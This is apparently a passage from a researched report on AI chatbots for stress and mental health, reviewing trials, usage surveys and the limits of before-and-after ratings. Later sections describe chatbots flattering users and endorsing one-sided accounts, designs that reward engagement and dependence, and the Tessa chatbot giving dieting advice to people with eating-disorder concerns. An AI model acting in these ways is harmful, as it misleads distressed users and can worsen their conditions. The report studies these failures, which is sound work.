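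On a 27-point scale, depression scores improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety or well-being, and the trial did not use a stress scale.

The difference between the two chatbots was tiny on every measure, but the trial was too small to show that they work equally well. For depression, the confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations for ChatMind to one of 0.39 for ChatGPT, and either would matter to users. Kuta planned the sample size around a very large effect of 1.24, which is unlikely between any two chatbots.

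In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind users had to enter a promotional code first, and the app's fixed format may have discouraged some of them. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers tracked ChatMind sessions through the app but relied on ChatGPT users to confirm their own. The reported dropout figures also conflict. According to the text, 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey, but a table lists 66% of the ChatMind group as dropouts.

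The ChatGPT group also had a schedule, instructions and two reminder emails a week, which is more structure than most people have when they turn to ChatGPT under stress. The trial is therefore weak evidence about casual use. But given its results, companies that claim their therapeutic design makes a chatbot more effective should have to prove it. Such a design might still be worth having for safety, which the trial was too small to compare.

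### Kai against group therapy

A much larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), compared a chatbot with face-to-face group therapy and a waitlist. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to one of the three for 12 weeks. At the end, anxiety scores were about 2.2 points lower on a 21-point scale with the chatbot than in either of the other groups. Depression scores with the chatbot were 2.0 points lower on a 27-point scale than on the waitlist. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes the depression results as similar to those of group therapy.

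*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about what appears to be the same trial, though it puts the number of students at 977. The trial, of students in Israel, tested Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and mixes open conversation with exercises from CBT and related therapies.

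Average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 in the Kai group and rose from 7.5 to about 8.7 in both other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. This can still be a benefit, because a chatbot might protect people during a difficult period. The 12 weeks probably included the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and students could message Kai at any hour, whereas the therapy groups met once a week.

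Group therapy did no better for anxiety than a waitlist, which is harder to explain. Each group had about 20 members, which leaves little time for each person in a 90-minute session. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can match good group therapy, let alone individual therapy.

Kai's users also spent far more time with their app than Mindsurf's did. They averaged 82 minutes a week, which would amount to about 16 hours over the programme, and 61% were still active in the last week. Students who sent more messages improved more. Shoshani and colleagues treat engagement as a central reason for the benefit, but students who found Kai helpful would naturally have sent more messages. The Mindsurf trial gives stronger evidence on whether more use helps because it randomised the length of access, and longer access made no difference.

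The results also call for some caution because the researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after they began to collect data, and because Kai does not work entirely alone. A news release on EurekAlert! describes a human support team that is available around the clock and steps in when the system detects acute distress. None of the published outcomes measures perceived stress, although lower anxiety and higher well-being make some reduction in stress likely.

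### Therabot and clinical symptoms

In a trial of 210 adults with clinical symptoms, Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than a waitlist did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms fell by 51% in users with major depression, 31% in those with generalised anxiety disorder and 19% in those with eating disorders.

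These percentages measure how much Therabot's users changed from the start of the trial, so they include any recovery that would have happened without it. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Jacobson calls the results comparable to those of outpatient cognitive therapy. But the trial had no outpatient therapy group, so his comparison relies on other studies with different patients.

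Therabot's results probably overstate what a similar chatbot would do for everyday stress. Its users had clinical symptoms, and Sohn and colleagues found that chatbots tend to have larger effects on depression in such samples. Users also spent about six hours with Therabot over eight weeks, which someone with a busy fortnight at work may not want to do. Clinicians monitored its replies during the trial, whereas usually nobody does this for a consumer app. The trial is still good evidence that a generative chatbot can help people with a disorder under supervision.

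### How before-and-after ratings can mislead

Companies can collect stress ratings from thousands of users without running a trial. In *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna*, McAlister, Jewell and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 5,549 users of Yuna, an AI coach that employers offer to their staff. Before each session, users rated their stress on a slider from low to high, which the app recorded as a number from 0 to 1. They could rate it again afterwards.

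Average stress fell from 0.54 before a Yuna session to 0.45 after it, an effect size of 0.56. This is more than twice Mindsurf's effect on the PSS-4, but it measures the change in the same people over about 20 minutes, with no control group, whereas Mindsurf's effect is the difference between people with and without an app over months.

Some of that change would have happened without Yuna because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a user's stress averages 0.50 and she opens the app when it reaches 0.70. If half of the excess fades by itself in the next 20 minutes, she will then rate her stress at 0.60. That drop of 0.10 is about as large as the one seen with Yuna, even if the conversation had no effect.

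The Yuna data are consistent with regression to the mean. Starting stress was the strongest predictor of improvement, and each additional standard deviation was associated with a further drop of 0.13. Since the average drop was about 0.09, users who started one standard deviation above average would be expected to improve by about 0.22, and those who started one below to end up slightly more stressed. The app may also help more stressed users more, but before-and-after ratings cannot separate this effect from regression to the mean.

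Missing ratings are a further problem, because users left no second rating after 75% of sessions. In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions, stress falls by 0.20 in 30, stays the same in 40 and rises by 0.20 in 30, so the average change is zero. Users who feel better are more willing to answer another question, so users rate 15 of the sessions where stress fell, 8 where it stayed the same and 2 where it rose. The average improvement in those 25 rated sessions is (15 × 0.20 − 2 × 0.20) / 25 = 0.10, so a chatbot with no average effect would again appear to work about as well as Yuna.

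McAlister and colleagues repeated their analysis with only first sessions and then with only repeat users, and got similar results. This makes it unlikely that a few enthusiasts produced the average, but both analyses left out every session without a second rating. The researchers say their data cannot establish cause and effect.

The data provide almost no evidence that repeated use of Yuna lowers stress for longer than a session. Users reported less stress at the start of later sessions, but only by 0.0003 on the slider per session, or about 0.03 after 100 sessions, and 62% used Yuna only once. This measure could miss a real benefit, because people who open the app only on bad days will report high stress every time.

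### What would isolate the AI

None of these studies shows how much the AI contributes. Mindsurf's effect of 0.22 on stress might consist of 0.20 from the exercises and mood diary and 0.02 from the agent, or the other way round. Either split would produce the same difference from a control group with no app.

The second randomisation in the Mindsurf trial seems closer to a test of the agent itself, since one group kept the agent and the other lost it. But the second group also lost the guided exercises, and both groups had already spent three months with the full app and could have learned from it. ChatMind and ChatGPT both use generative AI, so comparing them tests the therapeutic design around the model.

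To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same app and switch the AI off for one of them. Adding more groups could show how much of any benefit comes from having a conversation at all and how much comes from generated replies. The numbers below are invented to show how such a trial would work.

| Group | Fall in PSS-10 score | What the difference from the row above measures |
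|---|---|---|
| No app | 1.0 | |
| Exercises in a plain menu | 2.0 | The exercises |
| Same exercises with a scripted chatbot | 2.1 | Having a conversation |
| Same exercises with a generative chatbot | 2.5 | Generated replies |

If researchers compared only the first and last groups, they would credit the AI app with 1.5 points. The AI would add 0.5 points over the plain menu, and generated replies would add only 0.4 points over a script. People in the last three groups would all have an app and would probably expect it to help, so expectations would distort comparisons among those groups less.

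The two-week Woebot trial by Campellone and colleagues made the comparison in the last row, but it focused on safety and user experience, so it does not show whether generated replies reduce stress more.

*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* is a recent meta-analysis of trials in university students. Compared with no treatment or minimal help, chatbots had effects of about 0.41 standard deviations on depression (three comparisons) and 0.44 on anxiety (four comparisons). Only two comparisons tested a chatbot against another conversational program, and their confidence interval for depression spans about 1.5 standard deviations, which is too wide to show which program was better.

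With about 980 people in each group, a trial the size of Mindsurf's would have an 80% chance of detecting an added benefit of roughly 0.13 standard deviations, or about 0.9 points on the PSS-10. A smaller benefit would be a weak reason to accept the added risks of generated replies.

Companies are well placed to run this test because they can switch the AI off for a random half of new users who agree to take part. A few months later, they would have to ask everyone in both halves the same questions about stress, including those who had stopped using the app. They could also repeat the trial when they change the underlying model. The randomised trials described here had all collected their data by the end of 2025, and the models in today's apps may behave quite differently.

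## What users expect, accept and stop using

An app that lowers stress in trials can help only the people who use it. Researchers and companies often describe an app as well accepted, which may mean that people say they would use it, that people try it, that those who stay are satisfied, or that people keep using it.

Suppose an employer offers a stress app to 1,000 staff. In a survey, 500 say they would use it, but only 200 ever open it. After three months, 30 are still using it, and 27 of them are satisfied. The app's maker could truthfully report that half the staff are willing to use the app and that 90% of current users are satisfied, although 97% of the staff don't use it.

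Interest also dropped quickly when Danieli and colleagues recruited for their trial of a work-stress chatbot. Of 160 workers who attended seminars on work stress, 64 showed interest in the study, but only 29 signed the consent form. The trial involved weekly therapy and long questionnaires as well as the chatbot, so more workers might have tried an app on its own.

### What makes people willing

Many surveys of people's willingness to use a technology are based on the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. This model covers four beliefs: how much the technology would help, how easy it would be to use, whether people who matter to the user think they should use it, and whether the user has the necessary equipment, knowledge and support. In the model, the first three beliefs shape the intention to use the technology, and intention and the fourth belief determine actual use. Respondents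 rate statements about each belief, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers estimate how well the ratings predict intention. Many surveys don't check whether anyone used the product.

*Determinant Factors of Public Acceptance of Stress Management Apps* (Apolinário-Hagen, Hennemann and colleagues, 2019) applied this model to 141 German-speaking adults in 2017, long before ChatGPT. Participants read about an invented stress app and rated their willingness to use it at 3.1 out of 5 on average. About a quarter were highly willing. Asked what kinds of help they would use if they were distressed, participants rated apps about the same as psychologists and family doctors, below information websites and above group courses.

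A positive feeling about using such apps was the best predictor of willingness to use them. Once the researchers took feelings into account, the four beliefs in the model explained only about 1% more of the variation in willingness. Apolinário-Hagen and colleagues conclude that app makers should emphasise the pleasant side of using an app. But saying that a stress app would be enjoyable to use is almost the same as saying that one would use it, so the two answers were bound to agree closely.

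Half the participants also read that studies had shown the app to be effective and that leading scientists had developed it. This made no significant difference to their willingness. (The averages for the two halves, 3.37 and 3.32, do not fit the overall average of 3.10, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.) If the result holds for real apps, companies have little commercial reason to pay for good trials, because the evidence would not attract more users.

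*How mental health status and attitudes toward mental health shape AI Acceptance* (Fritz, Eppelmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses a more recent survey, in which 302 German speakers answered direct questions about AI in spring 2023. It compares what predicted finding AI useful in mental health care with what predicted using mental health apps, with or without AI. Only one factor, digital skills and knowledge of AI, predicted both. Agreeable people found AI more useful and people who had been in therapy found it less useful, but neither factor predicted app use in the final analysis, whereas distress did.

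Among people with low distress, those who thought AI useful did not use apps more than others. Each extra point of perceived usefulness on a five-point scale was associated with 0.9 more points of app use on a 28-point scale among people with average distress, and 1.9 more among those with high distress. A favourable opinion of AI may therefore lead people to use apps mainly when they feel they need help. The evidence is limited, because the pattern was not significant when the researchers measured mental health with a different questionnaire. The sample was also unusual in that nearly half were pastoral caregivers, and 240 of the 542 people who started the hour-long survey did not finish it.

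### How many people use chatbots for support

Surveys of actual use don't rely on hypothetical answers. GAO cites a finding that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used AI chatbots for mental health in 2025. This matches the result of *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,009 young people. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports how many adults use chatbots for emotional support, and its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks that figure down by age.

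| Survey | Group and date | Use of AI chatbots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | Ages 12 to 21, November 2025 | Mental health advice, ever | 19.2% |
| KFF | Adults, February to March 2026 | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% (28% of ages 18 to 29) |
| KFF | Adults, February to March 2026 | Talking through personal mental health concerns, past year | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | Adults, February 2026 | Emotional support, ever | About 10% (about 20% of those under 30) |

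The adult figures are more consistent than they look. KFF's 16% includes anyone who asked a chatbot to list the symptoms of burnout, even if they were not seeking emotional support. KFF's narrower figure of 9% is close to Pew's. None of these surveys measured use for stress alone, and they mostly cover use of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they do not show how many people want a chatbot in a stress app.

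More young people are using chatbots for support, but most of the growth is in occasional use. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) compares the 19.2% with 13.1% in a similar survey about a year earlier. That earlier survey is apparently the one that Brown University School of Public Health (2025) describes, in which two-thirds of users sought advice at least monthly, compared with 43% in the newer survey. Multiplying each survey's two percentages gives the share of all young people who sought advice at least monthly, which was about 8.7% in the earlier survey and 8.2% in the later one.

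The survey question may also have changed. RAND says it covers times when respondents felt "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", while Brown's description of the earlier survey does not mention stress. If the researchers added "stressed", some of the increase could come from young people who asked a chatbot about exam stress and would not have counted before.

### Users are more positive than the public

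In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 92% of the young users found the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND cautions that this could partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users by agreeing with them. KFF found that 85% of adults who had used AI for mental health information were at least somewhat satisfied, but only 27% were very satisfied.

Trust differs even more between users and non-users. KFF found that 62% of adults who had used AI for mental health advice trusted it to provide reliable information on the subject, compared with 16% of those who had not. Good experiences may build trust, but people who trust AI are also more likely to try it, and those who are disappointed may stop using it. A company that surveys only its current users will overestimate how acceptable its chatbot is to everyone else.

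The public is less worried about chatbots for stress than for more serious problems. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In the survey, 29% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who seek support with stress, 22% thought they do more to help, and 31% were unsure. For loneliness, 39% expected more harm and 19% more help. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, but they were almost evenly split on stress, with 32% expecting more harm and 30% more help.

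### What people want and fear

Adults who had used AI for physical or mental health information most often did so for speed. KFF found that 65% cited quick or immediate advice as a major reason, 36% cited feeling more comfortable looking things up privately, and 19% cited being unable to afford a provider. An app can meet the wish for speed and privacy without being as good as a therapist, since a person worried at midnight may just want a response.

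Götzl and colleagues asked young Germans in 2020 what they would want from a mental health app that uses AI. They surveyed 666 people aged 16 to 25, held focus groups with eight, and interviewed five experts, including psychologists and educators. Only 19% of those surveyed felt negative about AI in health apps. More than three-quarters wanted understandable content, helpful exercises and the ability to set their own goals. Cost and lack of motivation were common barriers to using such apps.

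All eight participants in the focus groups wanted to control how far the AI tailored the app to them, which one called "personalized personalization". Some wanted to change the setting later, so that the app could again suggest an exercise they had rejected. Two thought the AI should wait until it had enough data to make good suggestions, because poor early advice would put them off. Four wanted something like a help button for difficult moments, and two wanted the app to encourage them to put the phone down. Most of these wishes do not require a sophisticated model, and a developer could meet several with a settings page and a breathing exercise on the home screen.

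Young people's willingness to share data depended on the kind of data. Most survey participants would share step counts, heart rate and sleep times, but a majority would not let an app record their conversations or analyse the messages they sent. One focus group participant would tell an app how stressed he was but not why. His stress level would be enough for a recommender to suggest a breathing exercise, but a reappraisal chatbot needs the reason for it.

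Participants trusted universities and hospitals most and companies with commercial interests least, but people may not act on these preferences. In the KFF survey, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded such information. Some may have decided that the help was worth the risk, and others may have had no affordable alternative.

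### Speaking without being judged

Some people find it easier to confide in a machine because it cannot judge them. Malik, Ambrose and Sinha (2022) analysed 7,929 Google Play Store reviews of the chatbot Wysa in *Evaluating User Feedback for an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled, Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Mental Health*. In 201 of the reviews, users praised the lack of judgement. One wrote that people feel guilty if they just "go on and on" to a therapist, but not with Wysa. In another 594, users said they turned to Wysa when they could not reach a therapist, such as late at night.

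Of the Wysa reviews, 84.5% gave five stars and only 3.2% gave fewer than three. The most common complaint was that the chatbot repeated itself and misunderstood people. Malik and colleagues conclude from the reviews that Wysa is acceptable and effective, but the reviewers were self-selected. Wysa received 41,114 reviews during the year studied, while more than two million people had downloaded it. The three researchers, two of whom worked for Wysa, also excluded very short reviews and those not in English, and they had no data on how long anyone had used the app.

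The reviews still show what some users like and dislike about Wysa, but not how common those opinions are. They are also poor evidence that Wysa reduces stress. In 480 reviews, people said it did, but they could not know how they would have felt without it.

Confiding in a machine can also feel embarrassing. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of ChatGPT users, quotes a 25-year-old woman who compared ChatGPT to a close friend and felt "validated instead of being judged", but also a 23-year-old woman who "felt like a loser" for turning to something that is not conscious. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody. They may have valued the privacy, been ashamed, or not thought it worth mentioning.

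Fritz and colleagues found mixed evidence that freedom from judgement is the main attraction of AI. People who were less open about psychological problems rated AI as more useful, which fits that explanation. But so did people with less stigmatising attitudes to mental illness, and the explanation would predict the opposite. Freedom from judgement is probably a strong attraction for some users and unimportant to many others.

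Many people also want a human to supervise the AI. Götzl and colleagues cite a review of attitudes to AI in diagnosis and treatment, which found that patients and the public were open to it but preferred human supervision. Two of the five experts in their own study wanted the app connected to counselling services. In the trial by Danieli and colleagues, therapists supervised the chatbot and used what patients had written to prepare for the next session.

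This kind of supervision conflicts with privacy, because people who confide in a chatbot to avoid being judged may hold back if they know a therapist will read the conversation. For everyday stress, a reasonable compromise is for professionals to review the exercises and test the chatbot, and for users to decide whether anyone sees what they write. An emergency may justify an exception, but the app should tell users about it before they start typing. The app should also make it easy to contact a person.

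### The same chatbot with a different label

In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, Keung and So (2025) tested whether people dislike a chatbot's support because it is worse or because they know it comes from a chatbot. They had 110 people in Hong Kong talk to the same GPT-4-based chatbot about something stressful for about 50 minutes, but told half of them that it was a human counsellor. The chatbot waited before each reply for about as long as a person would need to read and type.

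Participants who knew they were talking to AI rated the support at 6.34 out of 10, compared with 7.12 among those who believed they were talking to a human. The difference is about half a standard deviation. When the researchers told the second group that they had also been talking to AI, their average rating fell to 6.61. Annoyance at having been deceived could explain some of that drop, but it cannot explain the original gap between the groups.

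Stress fell about equally in both groups. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants' stress about their chosen problem fell from 6.45 to 5.91 with the AI label and from 6.42 to 5.75 with the human label. Learning the truth did not significantly change stress in the human-label group. The label therefore affected what people thought of the support more clearly than how stressed they felt afterwards. However, the study was so small that it could have missed a difference in stress relief of almost one point.

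No human counsellor took part, so the study cannot show that GPT-4 helps as much as a person. It also lacked a control group that received no support, and stress about a problem may ease after 50 minutes of writing about it to anyone. Keung and So excluded 27 people who chatted for less than 40 minutes, some of whom may have left because they found the chatbot unhelpful.

Keung and So attribute the lower ratings to fear of AI, but their data give little support for this. They measured four kinds of anxiety about AI, such as fear of losing one's job to it, and none significantly predicted how people rated the support. Participants may instead have valued the idea that another person was giving them time and attention. A company could raise its ratings by making its chatbot seem human, but this would deceive users for no clear gain in stress relief.

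### How quickly people stop

Retention is the share of users still active after a given time, and the reported figure depends heavily on how the company counts. Suppose 1,000 people download an app and 600 finish setting it up. A month later, 30 open it on a particular day and 90 open it at least once that week. The company could report one-month retention as 3% (30 of 1,000) or 15% (90 of 600). Retention figures for two apps are comparable only if they are based on the same starting group, period and definition of an active user.

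Reyes and colleagues call high dropout a central weakness of digital self-help. In the Mindsurf trial, use fell from 82% of the app group in the first week to just under 10% after six months, even though the app worked. This was partly because half the group lost most of the app's features partway through. The participants were women who had agreed to join a study, so people who download an app out of curiosity may well stop sooner. Most users of the AI coach Yuna had only one session.

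Götzl and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the young people they surveyed had used a health app. Of those, 60% used one or two at least weekly, while 29% used none of their installed apps regularly. Use of stress apps alone is probably lower, because the survey also covered apps for exercise and sleep, and apps for stress management and relaxation were among the less popular kinds.

The focus groups help explain why people stop using health apps. Most participants had given up most of the ones they had tried. Half mentioned high prices or payment models, and two had stopped when a free trial ended. Three found an app too much work, including one who was tired of listing everything she ate. Two had stopped because they had reached their goal.

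Three of the eight used health apps during stressful periods such as final exams. Someone who uses a stress app for two weeks before exams in January and again in June may be using it sensibly, but a one-month retention figure would probably count that person as having quit.

### Why more use can mean a worse app

Companies track engagement, such as minutes of use or days active, because it is easy to measure and subscriptions depend on it. But engagement is a poor measure of benefit, partly because people who feel better have less reason to return, while those who are still stressed may keep coming back. Much of Mindsurf's benefit remained after most women had stopped using it.

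Danieli and colleagues' trial shows that engagement and benefit can diverge. After it ended, five of the therapists said in focus groups that the chatbot had made patients more engaged. They said it helped patients complete their homework, which was to write down stressful events and their thoughts and reactions, and left more session time to discuss what patients had written. They also thought most of these patients learned stress management techniques faster.

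Perceived stress did not follow the same pattern. By the end of treatment it had fallen equally with and without the chatbot, but three months later it averaged 18.0 on the PSS-10 in the chatbot group and 10.3 in the group that had only had therapy. This difference does not show that the chatbot did harm, because only 17 people completed the later questionnaire and Italy had gone into lockdown, with restrictions that varied by region. But the therapists' favourable impression was not evidence that the chatbot had lowered stress.

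A developer who relies on engagement can choose the less helpful design. Suppose a company tests two versions of an evening chatbot on similar groups. The first guides users through a ten-minute exercise and then suggests putting the phone away. The second ends every reply with a new question, so conversations last half an hour, and twice as many users are still active after a month. If stress falls by two points on the PSS-10 with the first version and by one point with the second, a company that looks only at engagement will choose the second. Software that learns automatically from engagement could make the same choice without anyone at the company noticing, and could also learn to flatter users or encourage dependence.

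Very low use can still be a warning. Someone who closes an app after one minute has probably not learned a breathing technique, and if most people leave at the same screen, something is likely wrong with it. To tell a bad app from one that has done its job, the company needs to know why people left and how stressed they are afterwards. It could ask everyone who cancels or stops using the app for a few weeks to choose a reason, such as "I feel better", "It costs too much" or "It didn't understand me". Many will not answer, but even some answers would help the company avoid trying to win back people who no longer need the app.

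## Wrong advice, excessive agreement and dependence

Outside suicidal crises, bad advice from a stress chatbot usually looks ordinary. The reply is friendly and well written but may be false, unsuitable for the user, too quick to agree, or soothing in a way that prolongs the problem.

### How bad advice comes about

A language model produces likely text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. Suppose a woman on the contraceptive pill asks a chatbot about herbal remedies for stress, and it recommends St John's wort as gentle and free of interactions. St John's wort can make the pill less effective. The reply sounds no different from a correct one, and she may not know enough to notice the mistake.

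Other advice is sound in general but wrong for the person. A man who writes that he is exhausted and can't cope may get a sleep routine and a relaxation exercise. These are reasonable suggestions for stress, but if he has anaemia or an underactive thyroid, they may delay a blood test by months. A woman who says her partner's temper stresses her might get a reappraisal exercise that involves seeing his outbursts in a kinder light. If he is abusing her, she needs safety and outside help, and the exercise encourages her to doubt her own judgement. The chatbot has only what users type, and they may not mention the most important fact or even know it. Unlike a breathing recording, however, a chatbot can ask how long the tiredness has lasted or whether the user feels safe at home.

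A chatbot may also agree with a distorted account. For example, an employee writes that her manager left her out of a meeting to humiliate her, and the chatbot replies that this was cruel, although it has only her side of the story and the manager may simply have forgotten. Such replies come partly from training. Developers ask raters to choose the better of two replies, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Even a slight preference for agreeable replies can become a strong habit in the trained model. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, argues that models trained this way learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement. A reply such as "I can see why that hurt" would support the employee without endorsing her unverified claim that the manager meant to hurt her.

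Reassurance can do harm even when it is true. A user who dreads Monday's team meeting asks whether it is all right to skip it, and the chatbot tells him to put himself first. His immediate relief makes skipping the next meeting more tempting, and he never finds out that he could have coped. A chatbot will also keep answering someone who asks every evening whether an email sounded rude, long after a friend would have tired of the question. That person may feel better for an hour and then need to ask again.

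### How much chatbots agree and whether it matters

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI advice with human advice, covering 11 models and more than 11,000 requests and statements. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did.

For one dataset, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This is limited evidence of excessive agreement, because the models could err only towards leniency on these posts, and random guessing would also have sided with the poster about half the time.

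In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than the others. Across the experiments, participants also trusted sycophantic replies more and were more willing to use the chatbot again. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, a neutral, machine-like tone did not weaken the effect on participants' judgement, so a developer can't solve the problem by making the chatbot sound less warm.

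These experiments compared one chatbot with another, so they do not show that an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) includes that comparison. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with a standard chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or none.

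The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push them apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less but did not push them apart, and users found it less useful than the standard one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

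They think the standard chatbot helped because it gave people useful information along with the flattery. That explanation is plausible for investing, where a chatbot has facts that the user lacks. It applies less well to the employee who missed the meeting, since the chatbot has no way to find out what her manager was thinking. For conversations about stress, which are often about other people, the results of Cheng and colleagues are probably the better guide.

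Chatbots should be more careful when a user is distressed, but often they are not. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) describes a test in which distressed users asked six commercial models to approve a premature decision. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 100, adding points for encouragement and praise and deducting them for warnings and advice to wait. Only Claude Opus became more cautious when users were distressed. In one conversation, which scored 9.4, it asked whether the user wanted to go somewhere new or to escape from where they were.

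Developers can also overcorrect for excessive agreement. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored eight widely used models separately on whether they stuck to the evidence and whether they acknowledged the user's feelings. In one of their examples, a team lead is angry about a colleague's missed deadline and suspects the delay was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that a missed deadline does not prove intent. A model can fail by calling the colleague malicious, or by correcting the facts and ignoring the anger.

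In ten-turn conversations with a persistent simulated user, the models tended to give in. When the researchers instructed them to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold or dismissive. The test scenarios were probably harder than everyday conversations, because the researchers wrote two versions of each and, if another model failed only one, kept that one. Still, the result suggests that one line in the system prompt may not be enough to fix sycophancy. GAO likewise notes that there is no universal fix, and that companies have to adjust several things, including the signals that reward a model during training.

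According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Both scores are low, but they come from the models' maker and are not specific to conversations about stress.

### Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, shows how a company can turn a tested program into an untested one. Researchers based its scripted sessions on an existing CBT-based course. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) compared Tessa with a waitlist in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more with Tessa (effect size 0.20 after three months and 0.19 after six), and the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. Depression and anxiety did not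 improve more than on the waitlist.

The scripted version made mistakes too. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the developers' review of about 52,000 user comments. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa gave a stock reply that it was "awesome" she could remember feeling confident, and offered to help her feel that way more often.

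The developers replaced most of this automatic praise with neutral wording and used software that detected whether an answer was positive or negative. By March 2020 they had made many such changes, and they found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments they reviewed from then on. The reading took no more than 60 hours in total, which was feasible partly because Tessa had a limited stock of replies and corrections to them were permanent.

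*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites a similar mistake as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it contained an AI component. But a program that praises users whatever they write is still following a bad rule, and the AI component only helped Tessa choose among prewritten replies.

That changed in 2022, when Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The following spring, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) decided to close its long-running helpline and promoted Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried it in May 2023. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories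 a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

Tessa's advice is common for people on a diet, but a focus on losing weight can fuel an eating disorder. The chatbot's makers should have expected this advice to harm people seeking help with eating disorders. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later, on 30 May.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. The head of Cass said the change was part of their contract. NEDA had passed on an earlier complaint in October 2022, after Tessa urged a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass said this text was prewritten, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the researchers behind Tessa, denied that her team had written it.

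Whichever account is right, the trial tested a program that could not compose its own answers. Its results still applied to that program, but they provided no evidence about the feature that Cass added later. The same problem arises when the maker of a stress app adds an LLM and keeps citing a trial of the scripted version. This could easily happen, because 31 of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed tested chatbots that choose from stored replies.

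The trial of Woebot's generative version suggests that generated replies need not be worse. But Woebot's researchers filtered the replies and checked them afterwards, whereas Tessa's users had to discover the dieting advice themselves.

### Tests with simulated users

A Stanford-led study drew attention in 2025 by reporting stigma and inappropriate replies in chatbots, but developers have since replaced the models of that time. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of nine general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

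Another LLM played 30 simulated users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or a tendency to mania, with one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or becoming close to the chatbot. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of the nine models, for a total of 810 conversations. A separate LLM scored the replies from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

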